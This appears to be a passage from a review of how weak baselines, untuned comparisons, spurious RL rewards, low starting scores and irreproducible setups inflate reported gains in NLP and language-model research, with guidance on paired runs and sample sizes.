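A weak baseline can survive for years if nobody checks it against something simpler. For the answer-selection task, Crane also tried simply scoring each candidate sentence by adding up the weights of the words it shares with the question:

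score = Σ log( number of documents / number of documents containing the word ).

The sum leaves out stopwords and gives rare words more weight. For example, in a question about who invented the telephone, a match on *telephone* would usually count for more than a match on *invented*. The method does not learn from the training questions.

On TrecQA, a word count reached an average precision of 0.701. The eight earlier systems in Crane's list, published between 2004 and 2013, had scored between 0.419 and 0.686. Each new system could report a gain over the last one even though all eight scored below the word count. The next system in the list, by Wen-tau Yih and colleagues, scored 0.709, 0.023 above the previous system but only 0.008 above the word count.

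Yih and colleagues had already reported this baseline in 2013, but with an average precision of 0.653. Against that score, two of the eight earlier systems would still have looked better than the word count. Crane did not explain the difference of 0.048, which is larger than any single improvement that later systems made on the same version of TrecQA. The two baselines could have differed in the documents used to calculate the word weights, the stopword list or the way the program split text into words, all of which affect the result.

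### Faster optimisers and a slow baseline

Unequal tuning also affects research on training large language models. An optimiser is the rule for changing a network's weights at each training step. The usual choice for pretraining is AdamW, which changes each weight *w* by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w,

where *m* is a running average of the slope of the error with respect to that weight, *v* is a running average of the slope squared, and ε is a tiny constant. Researchers have to choose η, the learning rate, and λ, the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Many papers have presented optimisers that they claim are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

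*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given error divided by the number the other optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and a new optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

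Several of the earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, including a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW almost twice as fast. An optimiser as good as well-tuned AdamW would therefore have been nearly twice as fast as this baseline.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser by changing one setting at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the error by more than 0.003, and repeating until no further change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of training text, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. After tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast for small models and 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

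At that largest size, the faster optimisers no longer improved benchmark results. AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 67.0%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is far outside the range they tested. Kimi K2, a much larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

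Giving every optimiser the same settings would have made the comparison unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small tuning errors could also change the ranking. Soap and Mars are two other alternatives to AdamW, and on a model of 520 million parameters, doubling the learning rate from its best value erased Soap's lead over Mars.

Even a team that tunes its baseline can get a misleading result if something else in its code is unusual. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate and claimed a twofold speed-up. According to Wen and colleagues, their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage for models below 500 million parameters.

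Andrei Semenov and colleagues also compared optimisers carefully in 2025, but found that Mars beat Muon, the opposite of Wen and colleagues' result. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because of batch size, the amount of text that a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which suited their small number of processors, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier slopes, and Mars includes a step that reduces this noise. If they are right, each ranking is correct for the hardware used.

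### Random rewards that raised a score

The choice of pretrained model now plays the role that word vectors played in Kim's classifier. In 2025, many papers on mathematical reasoning started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, and improved it with reinforcement learning.

In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better answers more probable. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the push on answer *i* is proportional to

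(rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a push of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced correct rewards with worse ones and kept everything else the same. It tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before training.

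| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Researchers who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a gain of 20 points even if the reward did nothing useful.

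Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Rewarding wrong answers still helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Spurious rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. They also repeated two published methods, one that learns from the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. The gain from a method can therefore depend on the starting model, just as it can depend on the word vectors.

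### Why random rewards could help

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as Python code, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even when the training rewards were spurious. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

The shift towards code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. The model was originally right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of answers without it. With code in 65% of answers, those rates give 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. Using code in every answer at the same accuracy would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, but random rewards added 21.4 points. The model must therefore also have become more accurate on at least one of the two kinds of answer.

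In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but clipping leaves a net push towards whatever the model already tends to write.

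Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that was already more probable, while the older REINFORCE algorithm did not. The choice of algorithm can therefore produce a change that looks like an effect of the reward.

Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports results on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random and wrong rewards gave unstable results, and rewards with the opposite sign made its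 performance collapse. These results are consistent with memorisation, but the new problems were also of a different kind, and so hard that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards seldom gave the model anything to learn from.

Later work supports parts of both explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that unreliable rewards can make a model recall problems it has already seen, and that strengthening or weakening particular parts of the network raises or lowers this effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards can help even without contaminated data. In its experiments, clipping made the models more confident, but this was not enough by itself to improve their scores. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

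Random rewards can also change models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used them to study what a model can already do before training. Two starting models were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another experiment, an OLMo-2 model was trained on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The conclusion that random rewards work only on Qwen may therefore be too simple. *Mirage or Method?*, another 2026 conference paper, relates several surprising results of this kind to how well the starting model already suits the task.

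### Starting scores that were too low

The gains reported in these papers also depend on how well the researchers tested the model before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against the starting models' official scores and independent evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were far too low, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

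*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, 14.9 points higher than the score from Shao and colleagues. Measured from that higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would fall from 21.4 to 6.5 points, the gain from correct rewards would fall from 29.1 to 14.2, and the gain from rewarding boxed answers would become a loss of 1.1.

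These smaller gains are not reliable either, because the trained and untrained models were tested under different conditions. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under the better conditions.

Still, there is good reason to expect the better test to help the untrained model more than the trained one. A model can lose points because it puts its answer somewhere the scoring program doesn't read, or reaches the length limit before finishing. Reinforcement learning can fix these problems without improving the model's mathematics, and the 13.8-point gain from rewarding any boxed answer suggests that such problems were common. Chandak and colleagues recommend better prompts, a few worked examples and the right temperature, all of which can raise the score without training. Shao and colleagues had themselves noted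 that the model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one could give it a high starting score.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested released models under standard conditions, with settings chosen for each model. The table shows how much reinforcement learning added to the scores of different starting models on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition.

| Method | Starting model | MATH-500 before | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
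|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3% | +8.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | +13.3 | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | +12.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | +21.8 | +4.7 | +1.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | +15.1 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9% | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9% | +2.9 | +8.3 | +8.0 |

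SimpleRL-Zoo added 10.7 points on AIME 2024 to one 7-billion-parameter model and 2.0 to another, although the two had almost the same score on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero looks much better than SimpleRL-Zoo on AIME 2024 and slightly worse on AIME 2025. The 2025 questions appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so their pretraining can't have included them. Gains were smaller on those questions, as one would expect if training partly brought out memorised answers, but the 2025 questions were also harder for nearly every model.

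Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested on R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, added little. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but they found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across benchmarks.

The AIME figures are averages over ten runs and the MATH-500 figures over three, but each run generated new answers from the same trained model, so the averages don't measure how much the gain would vary if the developers repeated the training. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so a different set of problems could also change a gain by several points.

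The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model, but only 7.7 points higher than the same model trained with coin-toss rewards. The untrained model's low score doesn't affect the 7.7-point difference, which compares two trained models on the same test.

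## What attempts to repeat published results find

Researchers who try to repeat a published result often change several design choices by accident, because the original paper leaves out details and they have to guess. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) compared 513 published scores with those that later attempts obtained under conditions as close to the original as possible. Only 77 of the later scores, or 15%, matched the original exactly.

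### How far the scores moved

The comparison covered 34 pairs of an original paper and a replication attempt, with 549 scores. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, for instance because the code didn't work. Of the 436 replication scores that differed from the original, 258 (59%) were worse and 178 (41%) were better.

About three-fifths of the differences between repeated and original scores were larger than 1% of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5%. For a system with a published accuracy of 80%, those thresholds are 0.8 and 4 points, so many repeated scores differed from the originals by as much as a typical published gain.

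Belz and colleagues found it unclear why repeat experiments produce worse scores than the originals more often than better ones. One likely reason is that researchers tend to publish the best of several runs, while a repeat is often a single run.

Exact matches were much more common when the original code was available. In 2018, Martijn Wieling and colleagues picked ten papers with public code and data, and had a master's student try to repeat their results within eight hours. Of the 94 scores the student obtained, 60 matched exactly. The review's total appears to include these scores. If so, only 17 of the other 419 matched, or 4%.

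Researchers also disagree about what counts as successfully repeating a result. Four teams repeated the same study on grading essays and reported similarly large deviations from its scores, but only one concluded that its attempt had failed. A count of successes and failures therefore depends on each team's standard. Checking whether the reported gain still appears is often more informative.

### Sentiment towards a target

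Moore and Rayson (2018), in *Bringing replication and reproduction together with generalisability in NLP*, rebuilt systems from three papers on target-dependent sentiment. In this task, a model judges the opinion a text expresses about one thing, called the target. A laptop review might praise the battery and complain about the screen, so the right answer depends on which one is the target.

One of the papers, by Duyu Tang and colleagues, compared three recurrent networks on a set of tweets. The first was an ordinary LSTM, which takes no information about which words are the target. The other two used one LSTM for the words up to the target and another for the words after it, and one of them also attached the target's vector to every word. Moore and Rayson trained each network with 30 random seeds, starting from GloVe vectors trained on tweets, and scored it by F1.

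| Network | Published | Best of 30 seeds | Average of 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 64.7 | 64.3 | 60.7 |
| Two LSTMs around the target | 69.0 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Two LSTMs plus the target's vector | 69.5 | 67.7 | 65.2 |

The gain from splitting the sentence at the target was similar in the repeated runs, averaging 4.9 points compared with 4.3 in the original paper. Attaching the target's vector produced a gain of 0.5 points in the original but a loss of 0.4 in the repeat. Moore and Rayson also tested the networks on five other datasets, with one seed each, where attaching the vector lowered F1 by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

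All three published scores were higher than the best of 30 repeats, so the seed was probably not the only difference. The original paper did not give the number of passes through the training data, and Moore and Rayson left out one of the paper's settings because they couldn't tell what it meant.

Another of the papers, by Duy-Tin Vo and Yue Zhang, used a support vector machine. Its inputs were summaries of the word vectors around the target, such as the largest and the average value in each position. Moore and Rayson rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1. Vo and Zhang never mention this step, but the guide to their software recommends it, and leaving it out could change the results by about a third. Vo and Zhang also did not specify what to do when the target occurs twice in a tweet, so Moore and Rayson computed the inputs for each occurrence and took the median.

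With these choices, Moore and Rayson's accuracies were 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the published ones. Vo and Zhang had improved their system with lists of positive and negative words. In the repeat, the three best combinations of lists added 1.4 to 1.8 points, close to the published 1.5 to 1.7, but the combination that had originally led by 0.1 points now trailed by 0.2. Vo and Zhang had also found that word vectors trained to reflect sentiment worked better than word2vec, while Moore and Rayson found the opposite.

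Moore and Rayson nevertheless concluded that they had reproduced the results of all three papers. That conclusion is reasonable if "result" means the main pattern in each paper, but not if it means the exact ranking of methods with similar scores.

### A document model that lost its lead

Papariello, Bampoulidis and Lupu (2020), in *On the Replicability of Combining Word Embeddings and Retrieval Models*, could not confirm the main claim of a 2018 paper by Ruqing Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues modified an existing method for combining the vectors of all the words in a document into a single vector. The method fits a set of overlapping clusters to the word vectors and describes a document by how its words sit relative to each cluster, usually measured by straight-line distance. Zhang and colleagues instead used clusters based on the angle between vectors, which is how search systems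 normally compare them, and reported better results in classification, clustering and search.

For search, each document model was combined with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | Published | Repeated | Published gain over BM25 | Repeated gain over BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
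| BM25 alone | 24.10 | 22.80 | – | – |
| BM25 + word2vec | 25.30 | 23.78 | +1.20 | +0.98 |
| BM25 + distance-based clusters | 25.40 | 23.51 | +1.30 | +0.71 |
| BM25 + angle-based clusters | 25.60 | 23.45 | +1.50 | +0.65 |

In the repeat, word embeddings still improved the search slightly, but the new model no longer led the other ways of using them. Its original lead was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The repeated averages have 95% intervals of about 2.5 points either side, and much of that width is probably because some queries are harder than others. All the methods were tested on the same queries, so a test of the differences on each query would be more sensitive.

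In clustering, the new model scored 1.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, while plain word2vec vectors scored 31.5. In classification, the best methods on one dataset were too close to separate, and a simple word-count method scored highest on the other.

Papariello and colleagues searched for settings that would reproduce the published results. They tested 1,281 combinations of BM25's two main parameters, but the best raised its score by only 0.14. They also varied the length of the vectors, the length of training and the strength of regularisation. However, they had to guess how the original team had split text into words and which stopwords it had removed, and they didn't vary those guesses. When they used document vectors without BM25, every method scored well below its published value, including two older ones that don't use word embeddings. This suggests that the cause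 is a step all the methods share, such as text preparation, although nobody has confirmed this.

Zhang and colleagues had not released their code and did not reply to requests for information, so the cause remains unknown. The active-learning discrepancy was easier to trace to the difference between word2vec and GloVe embeddings, perhaps because Lipton had worked on both studies.

### Which words may be the answer

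A scoring rule can also change a result without any change to the model. For a word analogy such as *car* is to *cars* as *apple* is to *apples*, a program calculates

v(cars) − v(car) + v(apple)

and answers with the word whose vector is closest to the result. To keep rare words from interfering, researchers usually allow only the *n* most frequent words as answers. Novotný (2020), in *The Art of Reproducible Machine Learning*, found that papers had used values of *n* from 200,000 to 1 million, and that several influential ones didn't state theirs. He then scored the same published vectors with three values.

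| Language | 200,000 words | 300,000 words | 1 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 32.2% | 26.4% | 16.0% |
| Finnish | 71.2% | 68.9% | 60.9% |
| Polish | 68.5% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| German | 73.4% | 73.3% | 70.4% |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |

A larger vocabulary contains more wrong words that could lie closest. Accuracy fell by half in Hindi but hardly changed in Chinese. When Novotný used the original study's cut-off of 200,000 words, his scores were within 1 point of the published ones in nine of ten languages. The results could therefore be repeated, but only by someone who knew the cut-off. A team that scored its new Polish vectors with 200,000 words and compared them with an old result based on 1 million could report a 7-point gain even if the new vectors were no better.

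Letter case had an even larger effect in Finnish. Ignoring capitals raised accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2%, and the papers that used this setting documented it only in their code.

Novotný's other experiment compared starting values. The bag-of-words version of word2vec averages the vectors of the neighbouring words, which ignores word order. In 2018, Mikolov and colleagues improved on this by multiplying each neighbour's vector, number by number, by another vector that depends on its position. Their paper gave no starting values for the position vectors, and no reference code existed, so Novotný tried several options on English Wikipedia.

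| Version | Analogy accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No position vectors | 65.5% | 2.1 hours |
| No position vectors, three passes through the text | 70.9% | 4.7 hours |
| Position vectors that start as small random numbers | 51.0% | 5.0 hours |
| Position vectors that start at 1 | 75.0% | 5.0 hours |

Starting position vectors at small random numbers is the obvious choice because word2vec already does this for its word vectors, but it slows learning because the product of two small numbers is even smaller. Starting them at 1 avoids this, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing at first. Compared with a model without position vectors, adding them gave a loss of 14.6 points when they started at small random numbers and a gain of 9.5 when they started at 1. Position vectors also make each pass through the text slower. When the model without them made three passes, which took about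 as much training time, the gain shrank to 4.1 points.

### Audits by AI agents

Careful replication by people is slow. *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's ML Reproducibility Challenge, the first to be an official track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. AI agents can now examine far more papers.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues applied their system, AuditOwl, to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. For each paper, a language-model agent compares the scientific claims with the published code, and the system then tries to refute the agent's findings in a separate pass. Code was available for 87 papers, in which AuditOwl flagged 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of these as high or medium severity. It could locate code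 that produced every result it traced for only 8% of papers.

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, ran experiments as well as reading code. According to a Chinese press account, *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading conference. These papers were the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI completed 105 reproductions, of which 34 recovered more than 40% of the paper's claims and eight recovered more than 80%. Another Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but for the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is 7.6% if the correct total is 105 and 8.7% if it is 92.

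In a third effort, 1,221 volunteers used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the 19-day event, which was organised by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. An automated judge rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced and found at least one verified claim in 51%. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute.

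### Why results fail to come back

These low percentages combine several kinds of failure. Sometimes a needed file is missing. One paper in SAI's audit had a table of scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. In other cases the software no longer runs, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available. In all these cases nobody can check whether the result would have changed, so the failures provide no evidence about the size of a gain.

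A mismatch between paper and code is more relevant. One of the ICML papers advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its developers trained 6.31% in the model they released, about eight times as many. If a paper describes one setting and its experiment used another, the measured gain may be real, but it comes from a design that readers don't know about, and anyone who follows the description will test a different one.

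Finally, a repeated experiment can run as described but give a different score from the published one. This happened with Moore and Rayson's LSTMs, where a small design choice such as the seed or the stopping rule may have changed the gain itself.

SAI's figures give a rough idea of how much missing runs contribute to the shortfall. SAI recovered 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper. When it excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Missing evidence therefore accounts for a large part of the shortfall, but SAI still could not recover many of the claims in most of these papers. The remaining failures include broken code and missing files as well as changed results, and the press accounts give no breakdown. Iversen and colleagues likewise report that incomplete code and mismatches with the paper made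 up most of their discrepancies. We also can't tell from a discrepancy in the code how much correcting it would change a score.

Cost limits what such audits can test. SAI estimated that rerunning a typical oral paper in full would cost about $8,900 at cloud prices, and that 17 of the 105 would cost more than $100,000 each. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered its first 750 participants $20 of computing credit. Many volunteers must have tested smaller versions of the experiments, and a method that fails at a smaller size may still work at full size. In 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. These conflicts could come from the teams' choices or from mistakes by their agents.

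### Mistakes by auditors and replies from authors

An auditing agent can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. To check for false alarms, Iversen and colleagues asked eleven machine-learning researchers to judge 120 findings from 30 papers. The researchers considered two findings (1.7%) incorrect and 12 (10%) either incorrect or trivial. If that sample is typical, about 60 of the 609 discrepancies are incorrect or trivial, too few to change the overall result much.

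The check on false alarms doesn't measure how much AuditOwl missed. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides, cites a test with 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, in which the best system found 46.7%. Newer systems may do much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers found in papers from another field, policy evaluation. On papers with a single error each, the best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

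Missed problems would make the true number of discrepancies higher than 609. But an agent can also overlook a script that exists, which would make the 8% figure too low. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that automated checks of where a number came from establish only that the files are consistent with one another, which they can be even when the result is wrong.

Authors can often settle questions that the files leave open. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 74 figures and 59 tables in which authors could respond. Ten papers with unresolved issues went through a second audit, and their authors dealt with the remaining concerns by explaining or revising their work. Human reviewers found that every plot regenerated by a successful run within the computing budget matched the original well.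 This outcome is much better than SAI's, but the audits covered different papers and used different standards. Without authors' replies, a low reproduction rate measures how well the public files support a paper, and the authors may have better evidence that they didn't publish.

### Rankings and scores

Exact scores may matter less if the ranking of the methods stays the same. Belz and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Rodrigues and colleagues rebuilt six systems from a competition on understanding arguments. Only one system matched its published score, and the others differed by up to 0.036, but the ranking did not change.

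In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but those that did better on the original test sets generally did better on the new ones too.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One possible explanation is stable rankings, since a field can keep improving if its benchmarks usually put the better model ahead, even when the scores are unreliable.

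The ranking in the argument competition was repeatable, but the data contained accidental clues to the right answers, and the ranking may partly have reflected how well each system used them. When Rodrigues and colleagues ran the six systems on a corrected version of the data, the scores dropped sharply.

The image experiments also changed only the test set. Each trained model was scored on both the old and new images, so its starting weights, tuning and software were the same for both scores. The results are good evidence that progress on the old images was real, but they don't show whether two methods would keep their order if retrained with other seeds or starting vectors.

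A ranking that covers a wide range of models can be very stable overall even if neighbouring models often swap places. Suppose the scores of many models have a standard deviation of 10 points. A new experiment lowers them all by the same amount and also shifts each one at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the old and new scores would be about 0.995. Two models 10 points apart would almost never swap, but two models 1 point apart would swap about 24% of the time, because the random change in their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.4 points. A paper that reports a one-point gain is comparing models this close together. In this example, the gap would have to be 2.3 points for the chance of a swap to fall to 5%.

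## How to test and report a gain

Two models one point apart can easily swap places when someone repeats the experiment, so a team that wants others to trust a one-point gain has to plan for this before training starts. For a text classifier that starts from word vectors, the team could proceed as follows:

1. List the design choices, including the exact vector file, the treatment of capitals and unknown words, the data split, the software versions, the stopping rule and the scoring script.
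2. Match these choices across both methods, and rerun the old method instead of copying its score from another paper.
3. Give both methods the same tuning budget, using validation data only.
4. Run both methods with several seeds, using the same seeds for each.
5. Repeat the comparison with other settings of the choices most likely to interact with the method.
6. Test the difference, and report every run.

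Some settings should be tuned separately for each method. The Lion and AdamW optimisers, for example, need very different weight decay, so a shared value would handicap one of them. A fair comparison gives both methods an equal search for such settings. The team should also state whether "equal" means the same number of trials or the same computing time.

Researchers have more to report when they work with language models. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues ask for the model version, its configuration, the prompts and the software around the model. They cite a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

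A design choice is likely to interact with a method if it supplies the same information as the method or affects what the method does. A method that helps with rare words should be tested with several word-vector files and several rules for unknown words. An acquisition function for active learning should be tested the same way, because the vectors influence which examples it picks. A new reward for reinforcement learning should be tested with several starting models.

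### Fixing a choice or varying it

Using the same GloVe file in every run makes the comparison fair, but it tests the gain only with that file. Repeating the comparison with other files shows whether the gain is general.

Suppose the measured gain varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of *s*, even with the same vectors, and the true gain varies between sets of vectors with a standard deviation of τ. If a team uses *k* pairs of runs to estimate the average gain over many possible sets, the variance of its error is

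τ² + s²/k with the same vectors in every pair,

(τ² + s²)/k with a different set in each pair.

If *s* and τ are both 1 point, the typical error over ten pairs is 1.05 points with fixed vectors and 0.45 points with varied ones. Extra seeds do not reduce the τ² term in the first formula.

An average can also hide how the gain varies between embeddings. A gain of 1.5 points with GloVe and a loss of 0.5 with word2vec average to a gain of 0.5, which describes neither case. When there are only a few realistic options, it is better to run both methods with each option and report the gains separately.

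With two methods and two vector files, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average gain of the same size. If each combination is run *n* times and a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the average gain has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction, which is the difference between the gains with each file, has a variance of 4σ²/n. If σ is 1 point, a team would need about eight runs per combination, or 32 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point interaction in this example.

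### Randomising many sources at once

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues argue for varying as many sources of randomness as possible. They studied five tasks: sentiment analysis, inference between sentences, image classification, image segmentation and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each task, they varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds per source.

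Drawing different training and test examples from the available data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training data. Repeating the tuning 20 times, with 200 trials each, showed that randomness in the search caused about as much variance as the starting weights. Researchers who vary only the starting weights therefore miss the largest source of variance.

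Runs that share a fixed choice also share its luck. If *V* is the variance of one score and ρ is the average correlation between the scores, the average of *k* runs has a variance of

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

The second part does not shrink towards zero as *k* grows. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs gives an estimate no more precise than two independent runs would. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, many runs were equivalent to at most about two independent ones. When they varied everything except the tuning, the equivalent number rose to between two and 100, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning every time.

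These figures describe how precisely a team can measure one method's score. In a matched comparison, some of the random variation shared by both methods cancels out, so the benefit of randomising depends on how much the choices change the gain itself.

Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed a criterion for deciding whether method A is better than method B, based on P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher in a pair of runs. A team can estimate this probability by the share of pairs that A wins, then resample the pairs many times to get a 95% interval. It concludes that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. For example, 20 wins in 29 pairs would pass, with an interval from about 0.52 to 0.86.

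They tested this criterion in simulations based on their five tasks. Comparing single runs gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The new criterion gave a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30%. Comparing the averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, but only because a gain had to reach roughly two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement, to count in the simulation. A t-test also compares averages, but its threshold depends on the noise and the number of runs.

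The threshold of 0.75 is a convention that suited these five tasks. If scores are normal and the runs are unpaired, it corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations. A real gain of half a standard deviation gives a probability of only 0.64, so it would fail the criterion with enough runs. Some teams would still want such a gain, especially if the new method needs no extra resources, so a paper should also report the gain in points.

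### How many runs are enough

A team can calculate in advance how many runs it needs. Let *s* now be the standard deviation of one method's score across runs, and *d* the smallest gain worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain with a test at the 5% level, each method needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. For a gain of half a standard deviation, this is 2 × 7.84 × 4 = 62.7, or 63 runs of each method.

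Pairing reduces this number. If each run of the new method shares its data split, data order and seed with a run of the old one, some of the luck affects both scores and drops out of their difference. With a correlation of ρ between paired scores, the number of pairs is

n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d².

| Gain to detect | Unpaired runs per method | Pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
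| Half a standard deviation | 63 | 32 |
| One standard deviation | 16 | 8 |

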